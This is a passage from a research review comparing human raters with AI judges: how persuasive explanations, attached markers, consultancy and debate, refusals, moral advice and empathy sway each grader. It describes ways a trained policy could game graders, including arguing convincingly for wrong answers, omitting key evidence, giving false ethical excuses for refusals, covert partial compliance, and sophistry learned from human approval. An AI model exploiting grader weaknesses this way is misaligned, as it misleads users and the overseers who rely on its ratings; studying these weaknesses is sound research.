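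Relying on an explanation may be sensible for a judge that doesn't know the answer, and the judges were right only about 52% of the time when they answered the questions themselves. Cai and colleagues therefore built a separate set of easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on average. Persuasive arguments still reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected, from 84% to 77%. Knowing the answer seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

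Explanations made two judges stricter on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% when they came with one. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded about as much to empty text as to a real explanation, so the content seems to have had little influence on it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at separating right from wrong, but explanations misled it on another set of images. The eight open-weight judges fared worst, dropping about 20 points on average.

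Simple instructions gave partial protection. Telling ten of the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with persuasive arguments alone, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The benefit varied widely, and one judge did slightly worse with the conservative instruction. These results have no human comparison, because people only checked the quality of a sample of the questions and explanations.

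### The same kinds of marker shown to people and judges

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, come closest to a direct comparison. They took answers to questions from nine benchmarks and added markers without changing the original prose. One marker was a statement that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and another attributed the answer to an extremist. A third combined "citation needed" tags with a note that no source supported the claims. A fourth labeled the answer as raw AI output that nobody had reviewed. Seven model judges scored each version from 1 to 10.

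To find out whether the markers justified a lower score, the researchers had three computer science graduates each rate 250 pairs of answers for each of the four kinds of marker. Each pair contained an original answer and the same answer with a marker. The graduates used a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the two versions were equally good and 1 meant that the marked version was much worse.

The table shows the results for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the human ratings of overall quality. Each percentage is the change as a share of the scale's full range.

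| Marker | Change in the judge's score | People's average rating (3 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers found the answer unhelpful | −1.56 (17%) | 2.97 (0.8%) |
| An extremist provided the answer | −0.94 (10%) | 2.98 (0.5%) |
| The claims have no cited source | −0.79 (9%) | 2.96 (1.0%) |
| Nobody has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 (6%) | 2.99 (0.3%) |

#### What the equivalence test establishes

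An ordinary significance test checks whether the data show a difference, but it may find none simply because the sample was too small. An *equivalence test* instead assumes there is a difference large enough to matter and checks whether the data rule it out. The experimenter must first set the margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter.

Xu and colleagues chose a margin of 0.30 points on either side of 3. They used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true average rating of 2.70 or lower and the other to rule out 3.30 or higher. As *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains, the procedure supports equivalence only if both tests reject those values. Both did for all four markers, on overall quality and on factual consistency, logic and completeness.

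The margin is fairly generous at 7.5% of the distance between the ends of the five-point scale, while the statistical paper gives 1% as typical for answers on a bounded scale. But the people's averages were all within 0.04 of the midpoint, so a margin half as wide would probably have given the same result. On the judge's scale, 7.5% is about 0.68 points, so the judge's drop of 0.57 for unreviewed output would also count as equivalent. For the other three markers, the judge's scores moved by more than 0.68 points.

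#### How far the comparison goes

People saw the two versions side by side, so they could easily notice that the prose was the same, while the judge scored each version separately. This difference alone could make people look steadier than the judge. A fairer test would show each person only one version, as Morabito and colleagues did with their descriptions of models. The graduates may also have been more careful than crowdworkers paid by the task.

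Llama 3.1 8B was one of the more susceptible judges in the table. Across the seven kinds of negative change that Xu and colleagues tested, it lowered its scores by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4.1. The researchers do not compare GPT-4.1 with people marker by marker. One of the seven changes put "GPT-2:" in front of the answer, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.38 points, whereas "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. So a model's reputation can affect a judge as well as a person, but the researchers left this label out of their human test.

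Some changes in wording affected people and the judge similarly. Xu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite answers in a more emotional or more scholarly tone. People rated the rewritten answers as equivalent to the originals, and the average score from Llama 3.1 8B changed by less than 0.2 points.

The judge's reactions to the markers were regular enough to find inside the model. For each kind of bias, the researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Pushing the activations in that direction lowered the score of an unmarked answer, and pushing them the opposite way restored the score of a marked one. Random pushes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Training can exploit errors this regular if the policy can gain from them.

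Statements such as "nobody has reviewed this" and "these claims have no source" may be true and useful to the reader. A judge that deducts points for them rewards a policy for leaving them out.

Most positive markers had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, though a note that reviewers had liked the answer lowered the average score it gave. The clear exception was a note that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined", which raised the average from 5.84 to 6.61. This note adds a claim of care to an unchanged answer, which is the simplest form of a performed value. Xu and colleagues designed their human test around the negative markers and compared its results only with the judge's score drops, so the test doesn't show whether people would reward the same claim.

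Markers like these may also be the easiest displays for people to discount, because they are separate from the answer. An assertive tone, which runs through every sentence, misled the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study. Sympathy and caution usually run through a reply in the same way, so people who aren't swayed by separate markers may still be swayed by a sympathetic or cautious tone.

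## Human and model judges weighing the same arguments

In the wording tests, researchers added a chosen display to an answer. A policy can also learn to build a whole argument for a wrong answer. Researchers imitate this with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and a judge who doesn't know when it is wrong decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position. A rater who reads one persuasive reply and can't easily check it is too.

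*Debate* adds a second AI that argues for the opposite answer, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers also use debate to train models, but the studies here only compare judges.

Consultancy is an artificial test, because the consultant must defend its assigned answer even when that answer is false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a version without this requirement, to make the comparison with debate fairer. Consultancy scores are also hard to interpret, because a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time, the same as a judge who guesses at random.

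### Judges who could not have known the answer

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human and model judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. The AIs presenting arguments could read and quote the stories, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. When given only the question and two possible answers, people chose correctly 60% of the time and model judges 48%, so prior knowledge gave the models no advantage.

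People were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate, while model judges were right 54% and 76% of the time. The models are now long out of date, and the 21 people were better prepared than most raters because the researchers had trained 30 and kept those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

When people made mistakes in consultancy, it was most often because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A consultant can therefore mislead by leaving things out, and a rater who checks each statement for errors would find nothing wrong.

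Khan and colleagues also made the consultants more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using a language model to pick the most convincing. This helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, so the model judge's accuracy fell. The same method also made debaters more persuasive, but in debates the judge's accuracy rose. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with human judges.

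Asking the same model judge several times and taking a majority vote reduced its errors in debate by 19%. In consultancy, voting increased errors very slightly, apparently because the judge tended to repeat the same ones.

### Judges who already knew many of the answers

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent comparison. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded research into them and then given up. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side.

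The researchers collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. Each person picked a statement, followed one debate or consultancy, and picked again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The final gap of nine points between the two groups could be chance, since they contained only 92 and 80 people. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its improvement might have come from people guessing again. But in debate, 19 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one and only four moved the other way. In consultancy, 16 people moved to the right statement and 18 moved away from it.

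The model judges followed the same kind of debate, and the results varied widely:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
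| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4, in consultancy, where its accuracy fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

#### Why a smaller gain does not mean a more gullible judge

The models had probably seen many of these facts in training, so they started with high scores and had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy in consultancy but was still right far more often than people. It began with 162 right answers out of 192 and abandoned 22 of them (14%), while people began with 41 out of 80 and abandoned 18 (44%).

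Those percentages don't show that the model is better at seeing through a misleading argument, either. Many of the people had only been guessing, and a guess is easier to give up than something one knows. The experiment shows that people learned more from debate than most of the models did, but not which kind of judge is easier to fool when both know equally little.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison more even by instructing the models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at about 52% accuracy, close to the human level. Its accuracy changed little, falling from 51.5% to 48.0% in consultancy and from 52.3% to 50.8% in debate. With the same kind of instruction, however, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained seven and ten points, respectively, from debate.

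The consultancy average for Claude Sonnet 4 combines two opposite shifts. When its belief was true, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75%, and when its belief was false, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. This pattern would fit a model that tended to side with whichever consultant it heard. But its instructions were both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so the result may reflect how it weighed those instructions more than how easily it was persuaded.

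The small open models instead favored whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. This preference, rather than the persuasiveness of the arguments, caused most of their errors.

### Contested claims and borrowed beliefs

In an earlier experiment, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) also found that debate made people's judgements more accurate but consultancy did not. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy.

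The 60.0% figure does not show how often people accepted the consultant's wrong answers. Across the combined sessions, which Rahman and colleagues report separately, people accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong (the false positive rate). The difference between these rates, *J*, was only 0.21. People were still more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones, but a policy could gain a lot by arguing well for wrong answers.

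In 140 sessions, a human judge started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one. The judges kept the right answer in only 49% of these sessions. Judges with mainstream views kept it in 39.5% of their sessions, and sceptics in 60.9%. Perhaps people who distrusted official advice were also slower to trust a confident consultant, though the study did not test this.

Model judges did at least as well as people in these debates. Without special instructions, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%, almost exactly the human rate. With personas based on the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about vaccines and masks, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 77.3% when the debaters did not know the judge's persona, so tailoring the arguments to the judge made little difference.

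The personas raised accuracy here, but the false beliefs in Carro and colleagues' prompts lowered it sharply. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two methods may differ in how strongly they override what a model already knows. Prior knowledge also complicates Rahman and colleagues' comparison, because GPT-4o judged arguments it had written itself, on a subject its training data covered heavily. The 78.5% result shows that a model judge can outscore people on such claims, but not that it is harder to mislead than people are about something it doesn't know.

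### Panels of people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, a panel of both might catch more errors than either alone. Carro and colleagues tested this by having one person and two models read the same debate, then discuss it in a chat. The person didn't know what kind of partners they had. Human accuracy went from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

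The models lost most of their gains from the debate during the discussion. Those with a true assigned belief rose from 83.7% to 98.8% after the debate, then fell to 88.4% after the discussion. Those with a false belief rose from 22.1% to 32.6%, then fell to 24.4%. The two models in a room agreed about a third of the time both before and after talking. This was a poor test of a mixed jury, because the researchers had given the models opposite positions to argue and the person in effect sat through a second debate.

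Discussion among people alone did not help either. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after discussion, though they became more confident. Voting without discussion worked better. When the researchers grouped people's separate verdicts in threes, the accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's verdicts resulted in 65.3% accuracy.

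Voting didn't significantly help panels of Claude Sonnet 4, and seven copies did no better than three. Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models and given different personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that extra votes add little when judges make the same errors. But the researchers changed the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

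### People grading with an AI's help

Developers can also let a model assist the human rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several ways of doing this at Google DeepMind. Raters checked whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. A model that searched the web was right on 87.7% of the same 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

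People were still better than the model on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. The majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the model's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%.

Showing raters more of the model's work did not help. When they saw its verdict together with its reasoning, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly but worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong. They relied on its verdict too much. The quotations alone helped raters when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Cai and colleagues found a similar weakness in model judges, which accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation.

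The researchers also showed some raters two opposing cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This avoided over-reliance but brought no improvement. The result is less encouraging for debate than those of Carro and colleagues or Rahman and colleagues.

Assistance stopped helping once raters had practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Assistance that helps new raters may therefore mislead experienced ones.

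Experts also miss many errors in a model judge's ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted some of a model judge's ratings of teaching videos. Experts who reviewed the ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often noticed that something was wrong but didn't change their own rating.

A shared critique may also make human raters less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a research paper based on one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four people proves little, but we would expect a narrower spread if everyone relied on the same critique. If they did, a policy that learned to satisfy the AI critic could gain the approval of every rater who used its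 critiques.

### Which arguments change minds

Accuracy scores measure how often people and models are right, but not whether the same arguments persuade them. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models played the original poster and said whether each reply would change their view.

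The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models' agreement with the posters, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Chance agreement was 50% because half the replies had succeeded, and the best model, GPT-5.5, matched the posters on only about 59% of replies. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

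The researchers then estimated how features of a reply related to its success. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with more persuasion, and a ratio below 1 with less.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
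| Little overlap with the words of the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People responded better to replies that brought in something new, while models responded better to replies that stayed close to the post. The odds ratios for formatting were almost the same for people and models, and the human result narrowly missed significance, although Chen and colleagues describe models as more responsive to formatting. Models were somewhat more receptive than people to most combinations of appeals that included the writer's credentials or experience. Purely emotional replies, which made up only about 1% of all replies, persuaded 41.7% of people and 24.3% of models.

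A policy tuned to a model judge might therefore learn to repeat the user's terms and cite authorities, while one tuned to people might learn to sound fresh and certain. Text that persuades one kind of grader might not persuade the other. Rahman and colleagues' results support this. In consultancy, plain model judges reached the same verdict as people only 52.2% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 67.9% in debate. People and models seem to respond differently to a single persuasive case, and their verdicts agree more often when an opponent raises objections.

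But longer replies and replies with links tended to succeed with both human and model judges, so some displays could work on either. These are only correlations, and longer replies may contain better arguments. Khan and colleagues controlled length directly and found that their model judge favoured longer arguments.

There is also no human baseline for the low agreement. Each verdict came from one poster, and another person reading the same reply might not have predicted that poster's reaction much better than GPT-5.5 did. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which compares people and models as judges of debate speeches, reports results more favourable to models. Some models agreed with human ratings about as well as individual people did, although the models gave lower scores overall and separated strong speeches from weak ones more sharply.

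A model's susceptibility also depends on the role the prompt gives it. All eight models were harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 37.6% of all its judgements and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. When it was an observer, wrong acceptances fell to 8.6% and wrong rejections rose to 38.2%.

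## Human and model verdicts on refusals, moral advice and empathy

In most of the debate experiments, every question had a right answer, so researchers could count a judge's mistakes. They can rarely check verdicts on refusals, moral advice or expressions of sympathy this way, so they tend to compare graders with one another and treat a model judge as reliable if its verdicts match people's.

### Agreement is not accuracy

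Suppose two graders read 100 replies to questions like the one about paracetamol. Fifty replies add up the dose, and 40 of those also sound caring. Of the 50 that don't add up the dose, 10 sound caring. One grader approves every reply that adds up the dose, and the other approves every reply that sounds caring. They agree on 80 replies, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.6, a respectable figure for a subjective task.

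A developer then trains the policy on the second grader's verdicts until every reply sounds caring, but still only half of the replies add up the dose. The second grader approves all 100 replies and the first approves 50, so kappa falls to zero. The earlier check on ordinary replies did not reveal this problem. If both graders had judged by the caring tone, they would have agreed perfectly before and after training, but after training they would have accepted 50 replies that did not add up the dose.

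*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges with good validation scores on ordinary data often did little better than guessing on replies that a model gave under adversarial attack.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) recounts a 2023 result, often cited in favor of model judges, that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. This makes GPT-4 a fair substitute for a typical rater on the replies tested, but it doesn't show that either judged them correctly. A shared preference, such as one for confident prose, would also raise the agreement rate.

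Some researchers go further and use human preference to define a value. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that matter for harmlessness. They took pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data and labelled the reply people had chosen "harmless" and the other "harmful". An evasive reply that fooled the rater would therefore be labelled harmless.

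### What agreement figures for values can support

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in situations where two values conflict, such as a surveillance plan that sets security against personal freedom. GPT-4o scored how far each response followed a given value and whether it endorsed or criticised that value. To check these scores, the researchers compared them with scores from another model judge and three data-science undergraduates. Correlations between graders ranged from 0.735 to 0.804, and GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

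A correlation of 0.75 means that one grader's scores account for about 56% of the variation in the other's. That is good evidence that models and students recognise much the same values in a text. But a reply that says it cares about safety expresses that value even if its advice is unsafe, so a grader could do this task perfectly and still be fooled by every false display of values.

Correlation also doesn't measure a judge's leniency. If a judge gave every answer one point more than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), a Gemini 3 judge scored every model's replies higher than people did, by 0.36 to 1.08 points on average. Zhang and colleagues subtract each model's average score before comparing models, which suits their purpose, but a developer who needs a pass mark can't do that.

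Many checks on value judges are much smaller. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares its judge with one human rater on a limited sample, and acknowledges that agreement between the two does not rule out shared errors. The judge's verdicts under three versions of its instructions agreed with a kappa of 0.747, but this measures only consistency.

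If a model judge and one human annotator agree on 45 of 50 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If they agree on 45 answers for harmlessness and only 40 for honesty, the difference could easily be chance. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell who was wrong when the two disagree, or whether a second annotator would have done better. Fifty answers are enough to expose a judge that has misread its instructions or is close to guessing, but too few to rank values by how well the judge grades them. A sample of ordinary answers may also contain hardly any insincere displays of good values.

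### Users and model judges on the same refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a prompt, reads replies from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used its data to study refusals. It distinguished ethical refusals, which cited harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cited a lack of information or ability. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier that was right 88% of the time, and ran it on 49,938 pairs of replies. The classifier identified 2,655 ethical refusals and 3,202 technical ones.

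*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares human raters with model judges by having GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B choose between the same pairs of replies. The last two columns of the table show how much each kind of refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning, after adjusting for both replies' length and similarity to the prompt.

| Grader | Ethical refusals that won | Lost | Tied | Effect of an ethical refusal | Effect of a technical refusal |
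|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | −32 points | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | −12 points | −20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | −23 points | −29 points |

Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with users, and more often with Llama, but both models gave them more wins and fewer ties than users did. Users declare more ties in general, calling 31% of comparisons a tie for ordinary answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 3% for Llama. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because when ties are excluded, ethical refusals still won only about 14% of comparisons with users, compared with 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama.

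The judges still penalised ethical refusals, but less than users did. They also penalised them less than technical refusals, whereas users penalised ethical refusals more. Pasch suggests that safety training has led the judges to treat ethical refusals as a sign of good behaviour, but the study can't test this.

If the pattern holds in training, it could reward a policy for misreporting why it isn't answering. Either judge penalizes a refusal less for citing ethics than for admitting a lack of information, so a policy trained on their verdicts could learn to give ethical reasons when it simply can't answer. Training on users' verdicts would reward the opposite misreport. This is only a prediction, because the two kinds of refusal answered different prompts, and a false excuse might not work as well as a true one.

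### Whether users object to the refusal or to its merits

Users may dislike being refused even when the refusal is justified. If so, their votes are poor evidence of whether a refusal was right, and the judges' milder verdicts may be more accurate. Alternatively, most of these refusals may have been unnecessary, and users may have judged them correctly.

Both explanations have some support in the Arena data. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The tool left 70% of them unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. They did best on prompts flagged for hate (17%) or illicit activity (15%). Users apparently gave some weight to the content of the request, but not much.

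Pasch did not split the model judges' verdicts in this way, so the judges may have favoured warranted refusals or been lenient towards any refusal that mentioned ethics. Only such leniency would make them easy to fool with a display of caution. In the extreme case, it would reward a policy for refusing everything.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) separates the effect of a refusal from the nature of the request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations in public logs and recorded whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation source with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The method assumes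 that, once prompts match in content and risk score, chance decides which ones the model refuses. Leaving also differs from giving a low rating, since a user may leave because they accept the refusal.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Where refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but this did not make up for the missing answer. The ranking may reflect people's failure to recognise fabrications as much as a dislike of refusals. Either way, training a model on such ratings would discourage it from admitting that it doesn't know.

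In the most direct test of merit, *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people a motive for each request. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material that would offend people. Each person then read a reply and rated it on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and ethical appropriateness. Across 3,840 ratings, people preferred a full answer whether the motive was benign or malicious, and the motive made almost no difference.

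The researchers also gave the requests and replies to five reward models and to GPT-4o as a judge. Most of these graders changed their scores considerably when the motive was malicious, whereas people largely ignored the motive. On harmless-looking requests like the one for jokes, these graders moved from favouring answers to favouring refusals.

That supports the idea that users dislike refusals regardless of merit, but the comparison was uneven because the people had to imagine being the user with the bad motive, while the models assessed the exchange from outside. The requests were also neutrally worded, and the researchers had checked that no reply contained harmful content, so a full answer may have seemed reasonable even to someone who took the motive seriously.

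A paid rater, like a model judge, doesn't need the answer, and may not share users' dislike of refusals. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers asked to pick the less harmful reply favored evasive ones. The question a grader is asked, and whether the grader wanted the information, may matter as much as whether the grader is a person or a model.

### Refusing without saying so

Among the ways of not answering, people preferred what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a deliberately vague or incomplete reply without an explicit refusal. It lowered scores on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The researchers recommend it as a way to stay safe without annoying users, especially when the user's intent is unclear.

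They also write that partial compliance creates "an illusion of compliance". General information can be useful, but a reader who mistakes it for a full answer won't know to look elsewhere. An open refusal is less pleasant but more honest. The reward models and GPT-4o often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. People were therefore more receptive to apparent helpfulness, while the models were more receptive to apparent caution.

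The graders also disagreed among themselves. On another set of requests, which looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full answers highest whatever the motive, while others ranked them lower. A developer who changed reward models could end up with a policy that refuses far more or far less.

Presentation affects how users rate open refusals too. Among ethical refusals in the Arena data, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a win rate nine points higher, and refusals that stayed closer to the topic of the prompt also did slightly better. Longer refusals may explain more or suggest alternatives, and users can reasonably value that. But a policy could also learn to write longer refusals without getting better at deciding what to refuse. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts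 the blame onto the user, so users may be objecting partly to the rebuke.

### Judges' safety errors go both ways

The Arena data do not show that model judges are always cautious. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, compares a model judge with people who labelled 500 responses without seeing its verdicts. Of the 314 responses that people considered safe, the judge called 43 unsafe. Of the 186 that people considered unsafe, it missed only three. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the judge flagging harmless content because the subject was sensitive.

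The judges in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* erred in the opposite direction. Without a reference answer, they missed 66% to 76% of the violations that people had identified. This false positive rate was under 2% for the judge in the audio study. A reference answer helped in most respects but made GPT-4o raise more false alarms.

The tasks, languages and judges differ, so these figures don't show what caused the contrast. Both studies treat human labels as correct, so they would miss any display that fooled both the raters and the judge.

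### Moral advice: reasoning or tone

Studies of moral advice have mostly tested what people think of a model's writing. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations written by GPT-4 or by university students, without telling them which were which. The Psychologist reports that people tended to rate the model's passages as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. The test used only ten pairs of passages, and undergraduates' writing is not a demanding standard.

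*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) first compared a GPT model's moral explanations with those of ordinary people and found a small advantage for the model. Its second study compared GPT-4o's advice with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, on 50 dilemmas from his New York Times column, "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

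The word "perceived" in the title matters because the ratings alone can't show whether GPT-4o gave better advice or wrote in a way that people associate with good advice. The four favourable ratings also aren't four independent findings. If a general impression affects every score, as it did for Hosking and colleagues' raters, a warm, orderly answer could get higher ratings for morality, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy together.

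*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's advantage to how the passages were written. The original study's design does not rule out this explanation, since students and GPT-4 differ in fluency and polish as well as in moral reasoning.

One remedy is to make the styles more alike. For the pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers took 20 of Appiah's columns and gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a sample before asking it for advice. A single sample can bring the tone closer but won't make it identical. The researchers also looked for participants with knowledge and experience of ethical decisions. A stronger test would have the same writer present good and bad reasoning, each in a plain and a sympathetic style. If raters favoured the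 sympathetic version of the bad reasoning over the plain version of the good, tone would explain their preference better than the quality of the reasoning would.

These studies show that people readily credit a model with moral insight, but they also didn't have a model judge rate the same passages, so they can't show whether people or model judges are easier to impress.

### Empathy and counselling

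Empathy is harder still to grade from a transcript. A reader can see whether a reply names the user's feelings and offers comfort, but needs facts from outside the text to judge whether it reflects an understanding of the person's situation and whether it helps. A client, a trained counsellor and a crowdworker may each have good grounds for a different verdict.

Developers already use model judges for this purpose. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling agent that works from written client profiles. The agent produces several versions of each session, a model judge scores them on both the counsellor's conduct and the client's response, and the researchers fine-tune the agent on the highest-scoring version. The fine-tuned agent outscored general models such as GPT-5.4 and several specialist counselling models on every dimension the researchers report.

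The researchers based both the training reward and the final evaluation on the same published benchmark, PsychEval, so a high score could mean better counselling or a closer fit to the benchmark's criteria. The measures include established questionnaires on mood, depression and the bond between client and counsellor. Real clients answer such questionnaires about their own state, but with a written profile there is no patient whose depression could improve, so a better score can only reflect how the session reads.

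A fair comparison would have counsellors, lay readers and model judges rate the same sessions, including some where the agent sounds warm but misses a warning sign. Researchers would also need to track how real clients fare, because even experienced counsellors who agree on a transcript may be responding to the same reassuring language.

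## Training on human approval

Tests on fixed replies measure only susceptibility. Wen and colleagues ran the founding experiment on the exploitability of human approval. They looked for *unintended sophistry*, where a policy gets better at convincing people its wrong answers are right without its developers intending it. Most earlier studies had made models misleading on purpose, for instance by telling them to deceive or by designing a reward that was easy to cheat.

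### The reading and programming tasks

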